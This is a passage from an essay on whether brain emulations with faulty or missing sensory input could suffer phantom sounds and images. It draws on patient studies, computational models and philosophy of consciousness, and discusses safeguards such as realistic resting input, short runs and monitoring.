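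A proper search for phantom percepts would be fairly easy to design for taste. The researcher would give the cells a realistic resting rate and a rule for adjusting their sensitivity, run the simulated fly on normal input for a while, and then switch off the taste cells. If the motor cells for feeding later became active with no sugar present, and the cells between the taste cells and the motor cells fired as they do in response to sugar, the network would have something like a phantom taste. The researcher would need to check the whole pattern of activity, because 250 of the 377 cells that respond to sugar in Shiu's model also respond to water.

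A positive result would show that wiring copied from a real animal can produce a phantom, not only a network designed to do so. A negative result would be harder to interpret. Mineault notes that a fly's behaviour depends mainly on wiring that varies little between individuals, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. If complex phantoms draw on what a brain has learned, a simulated fly might produce none in the dark because it has learned too little.

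## The argument from patients to emulations

Simulated fly brains can't show whether an emulation of a human would have phantom percepts. For now the case depends on an argument that starts from people, and it has four premises:

1. The emulation reproduces the mechanisms that cause phantoms in people.
2. Its input is faulty in a way that sets those mechanisms off.
3. The emulation experiences the activity that results.
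4. It finds the experience distressing.

Each of the four premises assumes the ones before it, so someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, would give the conclusion only 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The conclusion is also false of most patients. If a fifth of people with badly damaged sight hallucinate, and a third of those find it mainly unpleasant, only 6 or 7 per cent of the whole group have unpleasant hallucinations. So the argument can at best establish a risk. That risk could be higher for an emulation than for patients, because a builder can impose faults that no eye disease causes.

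### Mechanisms that a copy might lose

A perfect copy of a brain would have every mechanism of the original, but people who build emulations will leave some out. These omissions are more likely to eliminate some phantom percepts than others.

Phantoms that take hours or days to appear probably need cells that change their own sensitivity, so an emulation that holds sensitivity fixed would not produce those phantoms. An emulation with some plasticity may still lack the relevant kind. *Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* describes a candidate mechanism in animals. The chemical GABA calms a nerve cell only while the cell keeps its internal chloride low. Intense noise reduces the amount of a protein that pumps chloride out of cells in the hearing pathway, and GABA may then start to excite those cells. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues makes each connection permanently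 excitatory or inhibitory, so an emulation built that way could not reproduce the switch. It might still develop a phantom by another route, because several different rules produce phantoms in computer models.

The sounds people hear within minutes in a silent room don't require slow changes in the brain's connections. They probably depend on resting activity in the nerves and on how much weight the brain gives that activity. An emulation with frozen connections could have both. The weighting may be harder to copy, since it seems to involve attention and chemicals such as acetylcholine. Zanichelli and colleagues write that models still largely omit this kind of chemical signalling.

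Ordinary tests might not reveal the gap, because builders will mostly compare an emulation with recordings from healthy brains that receive normal input, and many different settings can fit the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests in which researchers disturb the brain and the model in the same way. Without such tests, an emulation could pass every check and still react to blindness much better or worse than the person it copies.

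An emulation could also have a phantom percept without any faulty input. About a quarter of the adults in the Mainz survey had tinnitus. If a scan of such a person captured the raised sensitivity of the hearing pathway, the emulation could hear ringing as soon as it started running, even if its simulated ear worked perfectly.

### Absent input

Suppose that an emulation has the mechanisms in place, its cells can adjust, and its optic and auditory nerves carry nothing. The evidence from patients is then better for phantom sounds than for phantom sights. Tinnitus often persists after the auditory nerve is cut, and *Effects of auditory rehabilitation with cochlear implant on tinnitus prevalence and distress* reports it in most implant candidates who were deaf in both ears, and in 84.6 per cent of those with unequal hearing loss between their ears. Phantom sounds are therefore common after near-total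 hearing loss, though perhaps less common than after partial loss.

People who have lost an eye report phantom lights, but nearly all of them still have the other eye. The case for predicting formed images is weaker. Doane's volunteers saw their images fade in complete darkness, and the network built by Reichert and colleagues took longer to hallucinate when its input was blank than when it was noise. A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicts more confidently that an accurately simulated brain with no senses would start to hallucinate fairly quickly, because people do so after half an hour of deprivation. But those people's eyes and ears were still sending resting signals, so the evidence doesn't tell us much about silent nerves, and most of what they reported in the first half hour was distortion.

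Nobody has studied a waking person with no sensory input at all. The nearest case is hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut all the connections of one half of the cortex but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The other half still supports a conscious person, but nobody can question the isolated half.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded brain waves from ten awake children before and after such surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large area at the back of the brain in three. Between about 7 and 35 months later, the isolated cortex produced large waves slower than two cycles a second. Its overall mix of fast and slow waves resembled deep sleep, and in nine of the ten children it lay outside the range of healthy awake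 children. Colombo and colleagues infer that awareness there was absent or reduced. The inference is provisional because, in the studies they cite, people woken from sleep that looked dreamless said they had been dreaming in 12 to 45 per cent of awakenings.

By contrast, brain scans show near-normal activity in some isolated hemispheres. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied a group of areas that work together when people daydream or remember. In the eight isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse, activity in these areas still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but insufficient to prove it. Colombo and colleagues add that such networks can persist under general anaesthesia and in coma, which makes the scans weak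 evidence of awareness.

If an isolated cortex enters a state like deep sleep, an emulation with no input might have no phantoms because it would have little experience of any kind. But the operation cuts off more than sensory input. The other half of each child's brain also lost its links across the midline and did not slow down significantly, so the isolated half probably slowed because it lost signals from deeper structures, which include the systems that keep the cortex awake. An emulation of the cortex alone would also lack those signals, but an emulation of a whole brain would have them and would probably be more like someone awake in the dark.

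### Noisy input

Random spikes count as faulty input only when their rates are unnatural. An emulation whose auditory fibres all fired far too fast would probably hear a steady hiss. Even this dull percept would be a hallucination, because no external sound would be causing it.

The evidence for anything more elaborate is weaker, and comes mainly from the McGill masks, which let through uniform light, and from Reichert's network, which was tiny. *Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* reports that long exposure to moderate noise made the hearing areas of animals more excitable, with no measurable loss of sensitivity in quiet. Subtle damage to the ear might explain some of this increase. If an emulation's builder writes spikes straight onto the nerve, there is no ear to damage, so only the part of the effect that arises in the brain would carry over.

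Meaningless input can also help. Arts and colleagues relieved their patients' tinnitus with a fixed pattern of pulses unrelated to the sounds around them. So noise might mask a phantom while the noise continues, but leave the brain more prone to phantoms when it stops. Nobody has tested this by sending random signals down a healthy person's nerves for days, and the prediction that noise would produce formed images is tentative.

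### Whether random input feels like chaos

It is natural to imagine that an emulation fed with random signals would experience chaos, a storm of sensation with no order to it. Human evidence gives this little support, and some arithmetic helps to explain why. Take the 19,200 fast fibres of the simulated ear described earlier, each firing 18 times a second at random and independently of the rest. In any hundredth of a second they produce an average of

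19,200 × 18 × 0.01 = 3,456 spikes

For random, independent events, the typical variation is the square root of the average, here about 59 spikes, or 1.7 per cent. Each fibre is unpredictable, but the total hardly changes. White noise is similar, and people hear it as a steady hiss.

Brains seem to deal with noisy input in two ways. They can ignore it, as they ignore the resting activity of the auditory nerve, or they can impose a pattern on it. Some people hear voices in a hiss, and Reichert's network found digits in random dots. Neither response produces an experience of chaos. A voice heard in noise might be frightening, but the fear would come from hearing a voice.

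The reports closest to chaos involve input with plenty of structure. New implant users hear crackling and beeps, Stratton saw the room swim when he moved his head, and newly sighted children saw each patch of colour as a separate thing. In these cases the brain received patterns it could not yet interpret, and the confusion mostly eased with practice.

The arithmetic assumes that the fibres fire independently, which may not hold in a software fault. If corrupted data made thousands of fibres fire together at random moments, the total would jump, and the emulation might get bangs and flashes that it could neither predict nor learn. This seems more likely than steady noise to cause something like chaos. No one has tested it in humans across every sense at once.

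### Mismatched input

The human evidence is strongest here, because thousands of people live with badly matched input. An emulation of an adult brain whose connections can change should at first have illusions, such as hearing robotic voices or seeing things in the wrong place. These should become less troublesome over weeks or months if the mapping stays the same. Anything that stopped people from adapting should also hinder an emulation. In Held and Freedman's experiment, people wearing prisms of changing strength never adapted, so a programmer who kept adjusting the mapping to improve it would probably keep the emulation from adapting too.

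A mismatch can also hide a loss of input. Much speech software records sound 16,000 times a second, and a recording at that rate contains nothing above 8 kilohertz. If an emulation heard the world only through such recordings, its fibres for higher-pitched sounds would never carry any sound. Schaette and colleagues did roughly the same thing to volunteers with earplugs, and most of them heard phantom sounds. Telephones also remove high frequencies and don't give people tinnitus, but people use them only for limited periods, while an emulation might be unable to stop hearing through its recordings.

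The same applies to sight. An ordinary webcam covers well under half the width that a person sees with both eyes. If the builder placed its picture accurately at the centre of the visual field, the emulation would be blind at the edges, and patients tend to hallucinate in the blind part of their field. The operators might see a good video feed and not realise that anything was missing.

### Frozen connections, inexperienced brains and the other senses

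These predictions assume an adult copy whose cells and connections can adjust. The table shows how they change when that assumption fails. "Frozen" means that neither the connections nor the sensitivity of the cells can change.

| Type of emulation | Absent input | Noisy input | Mismatched input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult copy that can adjust | Phantom sounds or lights fairly likely, formed images less so | A hiss or shimmer likely, formed images possible | Illusions that ease, with phantoms where fibres carry nothing |
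| Frozen adult copy | Quick phantoms only, or those the donor already had | A hiss or shimmer that may never fade | Illusions that last |
| Never had normal input, but can adjust | Perhaps simple phantoms, which it may not recognise | Little evidence | May learn the odd format as its normal one |

The last row is the most speculative. It relies mainly on people born deaf, who rarely report tinnitus. They may have the activity but not recognise it. *Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* describes another explanation, in which early hearing may strengthen a class of inhibitory cells that then depend on steady input from the ear. Losing that input later in life would weaken inhibition that people born deaf never built up. *Lateralization Pattern of the Weber Tuning Fork Test* suggests that childhood deafness may irreversibly change the auditory parts of the brain.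 If so, giving an inexperienced emulation good input later might not make it an ordinary listener, with or without tinnitus.

It also matters how many senses are faulty. If only vision fails, the emulation can check what it sees by touch or by asking someone. The healthy senses might also shape the phantoms, as when sudden claps set off flashes in Vacchiano's patient. If every sense fails, the emulation has nothing to check against. We have no good human evidence about what happens then, because even the closest cases, flotation tanks and silent chambers, leave the nerves intact.

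### A thousand times real speed

An emulation need not run at the speed of a brain. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, an article based on an interview with the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, mentions the possibility of emulations that run a million times faster than people. Even 1,000 times is enough to change what counts as a brief fault. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

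86,400 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

An emulation running at this speed with its input disconnected would go through a day of deprivation in less than a minute and a half of real time. The table converts some of the human delays, assuming that simulated cells adjust on simulated time.

| Human case | Time for a person | Real time at 1,000 times speed |
|---|---|---|
| Distortions in Mason and Brady's dark chamber | 15 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
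| Average first hallucination in Doane's group | 30.6 hours | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Schaette's earplug experiment | 7 days | About 10 minutes |
| First hallucinations of Vacchiano's patient | About a month | About 43 minutes |

Conversely, if a technician disconnected the emulation's camera at six on Friday evening and reconnected it at nine on Monday morning, the emulation would be blind for a little over seven of its own years. A network fault of one second would interrupt its input for almost 17 minutes of its own time.

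Connecting a fast emulation to the real world is a problem even when nothing breaks. If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would show it a new one every 33 simulated seconds, so moving objects would seem to freeze and then jump. Reichert's network began to represent other things when shown one unchanging picture for long enough. Sound would be a bigger problem. People hear pitches from about 20 to 20,000 cycles a second. Slowed by a factor of 1,000, that range becomes 0.02 to 20 cycles a second, nearly all of it too low to hear, so the emulation would be effectively deaf even in a noisy room. An operator could avoid this by giving it a virtual world that runs at its own speed.

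Early emulations may well be slow instead. One computer thread ran Shiu's fly model 300 times slower than real time, and at that speed Doane's 30.6 hours would take more than a year. Tests on slow emulations could therefore miss phantoms that need time to develop, and the same software on faster machines might then produce them within minutes.

### Whether anyone would be there to hear it

Many people with hearing loss have no tinnitus, which suggests that stray brain activity doesn't always become an experience, even in a conscious person. A conscious emulation might likewise have the brain activity that goes with a phantom percept without experiencing one.

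The larger doubt is whether an emulation would be conscious. The usual argument that it would be depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On this view, tinnitus is whatever state arises in the hearing system without a sound, leads the person to report ringing, and makes it hard to fall asleep. If simulated cells produce such a state, the emulation hears ringing. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a related argument by Tyler Bancroft. Neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a product of the brain. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can describe physical systems to any precision, and computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious.

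That argument shows that a computer could calculate the activity. Concluding that the computer would also have the experience requires something like functionalism, because simulating a process doesn't always reproduce its effects. The philosopher David Chalmers has tried to justify this step with a thought experiment, which can be adapted to tinnitus. Surgeons replace a patient's nerve cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The patient still reports ringing, because the chips send the same signals the cells did. If the ringing had faded during the operations, the patient would be thinking clearly but wrong about something very obvious. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the experience survives. People who disagree can accept that the patient would be wrong.

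One objection to the functionalist case concerns how much detail an upload would need. Chomanski reports that Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, raises the possibility that consciousness depends on how nerve cells convert information between electrical and chemical form, and on the particular biological hardware that does so. If so, a model built from simplified cells would be too coarse. A more detailed emulation might answer part of the objection, unless living tissue itself is essential.

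*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues instead that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with a brain, while a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. On this view, more detailed software would not turn a simulation into a duplicate, but different hardware might, such as neuromorphic computers, whose components behave somewhat like nerve cells. If only duplicates can be conscious, the same emulated patient could hear a phantom voice on one machine and nothing on another, while giving identical reports on both.

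In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes the principle of analogy as a way to act without settling the dispute. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, it holds that we should assume an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says he expects no agreement or easy proof about whether software can suffer, and prefers to be safe rather than sorry. The principle gives no new reason to believe that an emulation is conscious, but a sceptic could follow it as a precaution.

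Phantoms make the principle harder to apply. Sandberg told Ars Technica that evidence against consciousness in an animal emulation would include electrical activity unlike the real animal's, or perhaps the equivalent of an epileptic seizure, although he found the seizure more worrying. An emulation with faulty input could easily show abnormal activity. A builder who compared it with a healthy brain might conclude that it was not conscious, when the abnormality was a sign of a phantom percept. A fairer comparison would use recordings from a brain that has lost the same input, such as that of a patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome.

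Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, argue that neither analogy nor inference to the best explanation is enough on its own to justify attributing consciousness to unusual systems, and they favour combining the two. An emulation's complaint about ringing would meet that standard fairly well if it came from a copied hearing pathway and the ringing stopped when someone restored the missing input. A phantom sound would then be a natural explanation of the complaint. A functionalist would find this more persuasive than someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel, so evidence from patients still gives the least support to the premise about experience.

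### Whether the emulation would suffer

Daily Maverick's *Mind uploading* (2025), an explainer by a neuroscientist, considers whether an upload could live in a computer without any senses, and notes that many people regard sensory deprivation as a form of torture. An emulation left running without input would be more like a prisoner than a customer in a flotation tank, since it might not have agreed to the deprivation or know when it would end. But most patients with phantoms are not in great distress, so the emulation's reaction would depend on its situation as well as on the phantom.

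An emulation copied from an adult could have insight into its hallucinations, since it would know, as Lullin did, that carriages don't drive through bedrooms. But with all its senses faulty, it would have only its memories to reason from. If it remembered agreeing to a brain scan, it could work out what had happened, and the explanation might comfort or terrify it. It could be right to take a phantom as a sign that its software was failing, whereas the patients in Menon's study who worried about dementia or psychosis were mostly mistaken about the cause.

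Memory of normal sight might make things worse. A copied adult would know what was missing, much as Bradford knew what he had lost when he gave up his life as a capable blind man, whereas a brain that had never received normal input would have nothing to miss. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* includes the gloomier view that the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for consciousness would have many kinds of deficits and would feel them. That may be true of deficits that cause pain or confusion, but the example of people born deaf is at least a reason to doubt that a brain must feel every gap in its input.

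An emulation could also have less control than a patient. Without simulated eyelids or legs, it could not end a hallucination by blinking or walking up to it, as patients sometimes can. Daniel and Mason's volunteers could leave the chamber by speaking, and perhaps because of that nobody needed to. Chomanski takes up a definition on which a party is vulnerable when it lacks something it needs, can get it only from another party, and that other party is free to withhold it. An emulation's supply of sights and sounds fits this definition. Unlike someone boarding a plane, who also depends on strangers to survive, the emulation never chose its position.

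There is little direct evidence that control over phantoms prevents distress. Walker and colleagues found no association between people's control over their hallucinations and their anxiety, depression or loneliness. But everyone in that survey could at least leave the room, so we can't infer from it what happens to someone with no control at all.

An emulation might also be calmer than a person if its builder left out the parts of the brain and body that produce distress. Sandberg has suggested "virtual painkillers" that would omit pain signals. These would probably do little for tinnitus, because the distress comes largely from what people think the sound means and whether they can sleep. Hormones might matter more. Raising a stress hormone in animals made their auditory cortex more active and led them to avoid sound, with no detectable damage to the ear. An emulation with a working stress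 system could therefore become more sensitive to sound as it became more upset. An emulation without one might be spared this, but it would be less faithful to the original brain, and we can learn little from patients about what it would feel instead.

Finally, the suffering might go unnoticed. Chomanski describes several philosophers' worry that engineering errors could make artificial minds suffer without their makers being able to tell. One of these philosophers, Thomas Metzinger, thinks we have a duty to minimise this risk, according to *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary of his work. Faulty input makes the worry more concrete, because a builder who forgot to connect an emulation's hearing may not have connected its voice either. An emulation that could speak might still keep quiet, as most of the German and Danish patients did, for fear of what people would think.

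## Ways to reduce the risk in an emulation

If an emulation could suffer from faulty input without anyone noticing, its builders would need safeguards before switching it on. Few people are available to design them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and their technical survey leaves out ethical questions. Most published proposals for safeguards come from philosophers and concern suffering in general, so applying them to phantom percepts takes extra reasoning.

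### Virtual painkillers and a good life

For animal emulations, Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which leave out pain signals. He told Ars Technica that they might work far better than real ones. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also wants researchers to give simulated animals a high quality of life, and suspects that existing virtual worlds might bore them.

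Painkillers would do little for tinnitus or the fear of going mad, and removing pain could also do damage. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary emulation whose makers might disable its pain centre from the start. This would probably impair Emma's ability to function, since it is hard to prevent one psychological state without damaging the rest of a mind.

Monotony poses a more direct risk of phantoms than of the boredom that concerns Sandberg. A featureless virtual room would resemble the McGill cubicle, and Reichert's network began to represent other things after prolonged exposure to one picture. A varied world is therefore a sensible precaution against both.

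### Access, Monitor, Prevent

A more ambitious strategy against digital suffering has three parts: Access, Monitor and Prevent. Under the access rule, nobody may create an advanced digital system unless the laws of nature would allow a series of small changes to turn a normally functioning human into it. Each change may replace no more than a tenth of the system and must preserve the way its parts work together to produce behaviour. Nobody has to carry out the changes.

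The rule rests on another of Chalmers's thought experiments, in which someone looks at a red apple while surgeons replace their brain cells with chips that do the same job. If the finished digital brain saw green, the experience must have changed at some point during the replacement. Surgeons could then switch the parts back and forth at that point, making the apple flip between red and green. Yet the person would notice nothing and keep reporting a red apple, because every part would still do its job. The strategy's proponents find this implausible and conclude that the digital brain's experience must be similar to the human's. One could object that the experience might drift over about ten steps, each too small to notice.

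The argument gives researchers a way to interpret the system's activity. They can monitor it for whatever accompanies suffering in people, such as complaints, behaviour and patterns of brain activity, and prevent it from entering those states by shielding it from unpleasant stimuli or changing how it processes them. They can't simply remove its pain centre, because the resulting system would no longer be connected by small steps to a normal human.

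Shielding an emulation from stimuli would be the wrong response to a phantom percept, which arises because stimuli are missing. Monitoring for distress is also hard, because even with brain scans researchers have to ask tinnitus patients whether they are distressed. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* adds that Emma would spend much of its training in states outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists might not understand. An emulation with silent nerves is a clear example, since nobody has recordings from a waking person in that condition. The company would also have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which it could do by training Emma not to complain.

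*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint, claims, more optimistically, that emulation makes digital suffering measurable. Researchers could record simulated cells more easily than living ones, but they could use the recordings to measure suffering only if they already knew which activity goes with it.

The strategy's proponents admit that it rules out most designs for advanced AI, although it suits brain emulation well, and that the access rule would be difficult to check. Building the intermediate systems would break the rule, so researchers would need to establish the connection in theory, which gets harder as systems get more complicated. Allowing simplified emulations would make checking easier, but a model that is too coarse loses the link to human experience, and nobody knows how coarse is too coarse. This gap is serious because early emulations will almost certainly be simplified.

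### Testing how faithful the copy is

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that human emulation will one day work. They ask how builders should balance a model's accuracy against the computation it needs, and propose two sets of tests. One compares the emulated network's activity with the brain's, including how often cells fire, how their spikes are spaced and whether they fire together. The other compares the emulated person with the original on tasks such as finding a way through a maze, remembering figures and recalling personal memories.

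Some of these tests could catch the causes of phantoms. A simulation advances in small time steps, and halving the step roughly doubles the computing work, so builders have a reason to use large steps. Linssen and Koene warn that too large a step artificially makes cells fire in sync. In a simulated auditory nerve, this might turn a steady resting signal into bursts that the emulation hears as bangs.

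The tests measure how closely an emulation matches its donor, not how well it performs, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Likewise, an emulation of someone with tinnitus should hear ringing. Builders would have to ask donors about phantom percepts before the scan to distinguish inherited phantoms from those caused by faulty input.

Linssen and Koene suggest running the first tests right after the upload, before the person's new existence changes their personality and goals. These tests would miss any phantom that takes days to develop, so builders should repeat them later. Linssen and Koene also say that passing every test is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers do not yet have a general way to decode what spikes mean. A normal firing pattern is therefore only weak evidence that an emulation has no phantoms. They also warn that cheap, inaccurate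 emulations might develop mental disorders unknown in nature, and they want a legal minimum standard.

### Institutions to protect simulated minds

Chomanski doubts that ordinary regulation would work, because inspectors and officials are as likely to be selfish or ignorant as the scientists they supervise. He considers licensing builders, monitoring them and punishing abuse, but finds the precedents discouraging. Several studies found that compulsory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers lack workable ways to judge whether ethics boards protect the people in experiments. The main American animal welfare law excludes rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

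Chomanski proposes competition instead. If emulations could earn money, they could pay protection agencies and switch to a rival when one served them badly. Countries could also compete for emulated citizens and their taxes. Animal emulations cannot sign contracts, so he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He concedes that these people would profit from finding abused emulations, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to builders might limit the problem.

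Faulty input undermines this market, because an emulation that can't see, hear or speak can't hire an agency or leave one. Chomanski mentions a partial remedy, which is for the donor to sign the contract before the scan, if the emulation counts as the same person. The contract could specify what input the emulation must receive and require the builder to keep a record of it. Without that record, a court would have little way to establish that, for example, someone had left the simulated ears disconnected for a month.

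### Supplying suitable input

The remaining measures are inferences from patients, volunteers and models. Nobody has tested them on an emulation.

The easiest precaution is to give every optic and auditory fibre a realistic resting firing rate instead of zero. Healthy nerves keep firing in darkness and silence, so a rate of zero would resemble a cut nerve, and cutting the auditory nerve often fails to end tinnitus. The builder should connect this signal before tuning the cortex, because tuning a cortex without input could make it too sensitive. Researchers would lose a simple test of what the cortex does by itself, and they would need to choose resting rates from recordings that differ between species.

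A resting signal may not prevent hallucinations, because it reproduces only darkness and silence, and ten of Merabet's 13 blindfolded volunteers hallucinated even though their eyes were healthy. If an emulation's hearing pathway is already too sensitive, it could even amplify the resting signal into a phantom sound. Builders might therefore have to correct the sensitivity as well as the input.

Patterned input is better still, and it should change when the emulation moves. Held and Hein's kittens learned to use their sight only when their own steps changed what they saw. A simulated body would also let the emulation test a phantom by walking up to it or trying to touch it. But of the four volunteers in Doane's study who wore the mask while free to walk about, two still hallucinated, so movement does not make up for missing patterned input. If the simulated body responded late, the scene would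 lag behind each turn of the head, which would add another mismatch. A simulated body can also make it harder to tell what the brain model contributes, as in the Eon fly, where ready-made controllers produce the walking.

If an emulation has gone without input for a long time, it may be safer to restore the input gradually. In the gain model, a cell that has raised its gain to 2.5 would respond to a full input of 20, restored at once, with an output of 50, when its normal output is 20. If the operator instead raises the input from 8 to 20 in four steps of about 26 per cent each, and lets the gain settle after every step, the output never rises much above 25.

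The human evidence for restoring input gradually is thin. In nine of Merabet's ten cases, hallucinations stopped as soon as the blindfold came off, so a slow return would have prolonged them. Partial input might also be worse than none for some emulations, as it seemed to be for the patient whose hallucinations stopped when a patch covered the bad eye. Gradual restoration therefore makes more sense after months of deprivation than after an hour. It would take researchers more time, make before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret, and achieve nothing in an emulation whose cells cannot adjust.

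### Short runs and fixed connections

Volunteers usually took hours or days to develop formed hallucinations, so early runs should last only minutes. The limit has to apply to simulated time, because ten simulated minutes would take 0.6 seconds at 1,000 times human speed but 50 hours at the speed of Shiu's fly model on one processor thread. Operators would also have to restart each run from the same saved state. If every run continued from the last, 100 runs of ten minutes would add up to almost 17 hours of deprivation.

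Short runs end too soon to reveal how an emulation learns, sleeps or adapts to its input, or which phantoms would develop slowly in a longer run. They also don't prevent phantoms that start quickly, since people hear phantom sounds within minutes in a silent room.

Ending a run also raises a moral problem. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not pull the plug on a human, we may not do it to the corresponding emulation, which could leave us with many emulation "patients". He told Live Science that deleting an emulation and restoring it from a backup might be only a "partial death", which seems less bad because it loses only recent memories. He is unsure whether researchers may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one. If an emulation might be conscious, its makers should decide before even a ten-minute run what will happen to it afterwards.

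Holding both the connections and each cell's sensitivity fixed during a test would block the slow changes behind most phantoms in the models. Fixing the connections alone wouldn't be enough, because Reichert's network hallucinated when its units became more excitable, even though its connections stayed the same. An emulation with both fixed could still have phantoms that arise within minutes, are inherited from the donor, or come from badly chosen settings.

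Freezing the connections between cells also has a drawback for the emulation. Linssen and Koene note that these connections are the likely physical basis of memory. An emulation with fixed connections might be unable to keep new memories, so it could forget every explanation of why it hears ringing and be frightened again each time. It also could not get used to mismatched sound or pictures the way implant users do. Fixed connections therefore suit brief tests with good input much better than long tests with strange input.

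### Watching for phantoms and asking about them

Engineers could watch the sensory areas for activity that builds up without a stimulus, as it did in the seconds before Hahamy's patients reported hallucinations. They would first record how the simulated cortex responds to pictures and sounds, then look for similar patterns when there are none. The scans suggest that the build-up lasts two to seven seconds, which would be two to seven milliseconds in an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person. An operator could not react that quickly, so software would have to respond.

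The evidence for this warning sign comes from a study of five blind people, only three of whom provided the main result. Nobody knows how often similar build-ups of activity pass without a hallucination. Dreams and memories might set off false alarms, and steady tinnitus may have no build-up to detect. If the software intervened at every alarm, researchers would never learn whether the activity would have led to a phantom. Constant recording also conflicts with privacy. Linssen and Koene point out that outsiders could read an emulation's memories and mental states far more easily than a living person's. Gizmodo lists the right to conceal one's mental states among those that emulations should have.

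An emulation that can speak should be able to report what it perceives and end the run. Daniel and Mason's volunteers could leave the chamber by speaking, and none of them asked to. Orne and Scheibe's experiment suggests avoiding emergency buttons and alarming warnings, which can cause distress by themselves. A calm explanation beforehand would probably help, since many patients are relieved to learn why they hallucinate. But the explanation would also tell the emulation what to expect, making its reports less useful as evidence. Researchers could limit this by asking open questions about what it notices, as Merabet's team did with tape recorders, before asking about particular sights and sounds.

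An emulation's right to stop protects it only if someone honours it. Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, and they expect operators and regulators to disagree about whether to comply. An emulation may want to stop without wanting to die, so it should also be able to ask for a pause, better input or another person's company.

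Some emulations might not ask for help because their voice is disconnected, because they don't recognise a lifelong phantom as abnormal, or because they are emulations of animals such as mice. A lack of complaints would therefore not show that they were unaffected. For animals, researchers could adapt the behavioural tests used to detect tinnitus in guinea pigs, and check whether a simulated animal that has lost its hearing behaves in silence as if it hears a sound. The test would miss an animal that heard a phantom sound but couldn't move its simulated body.
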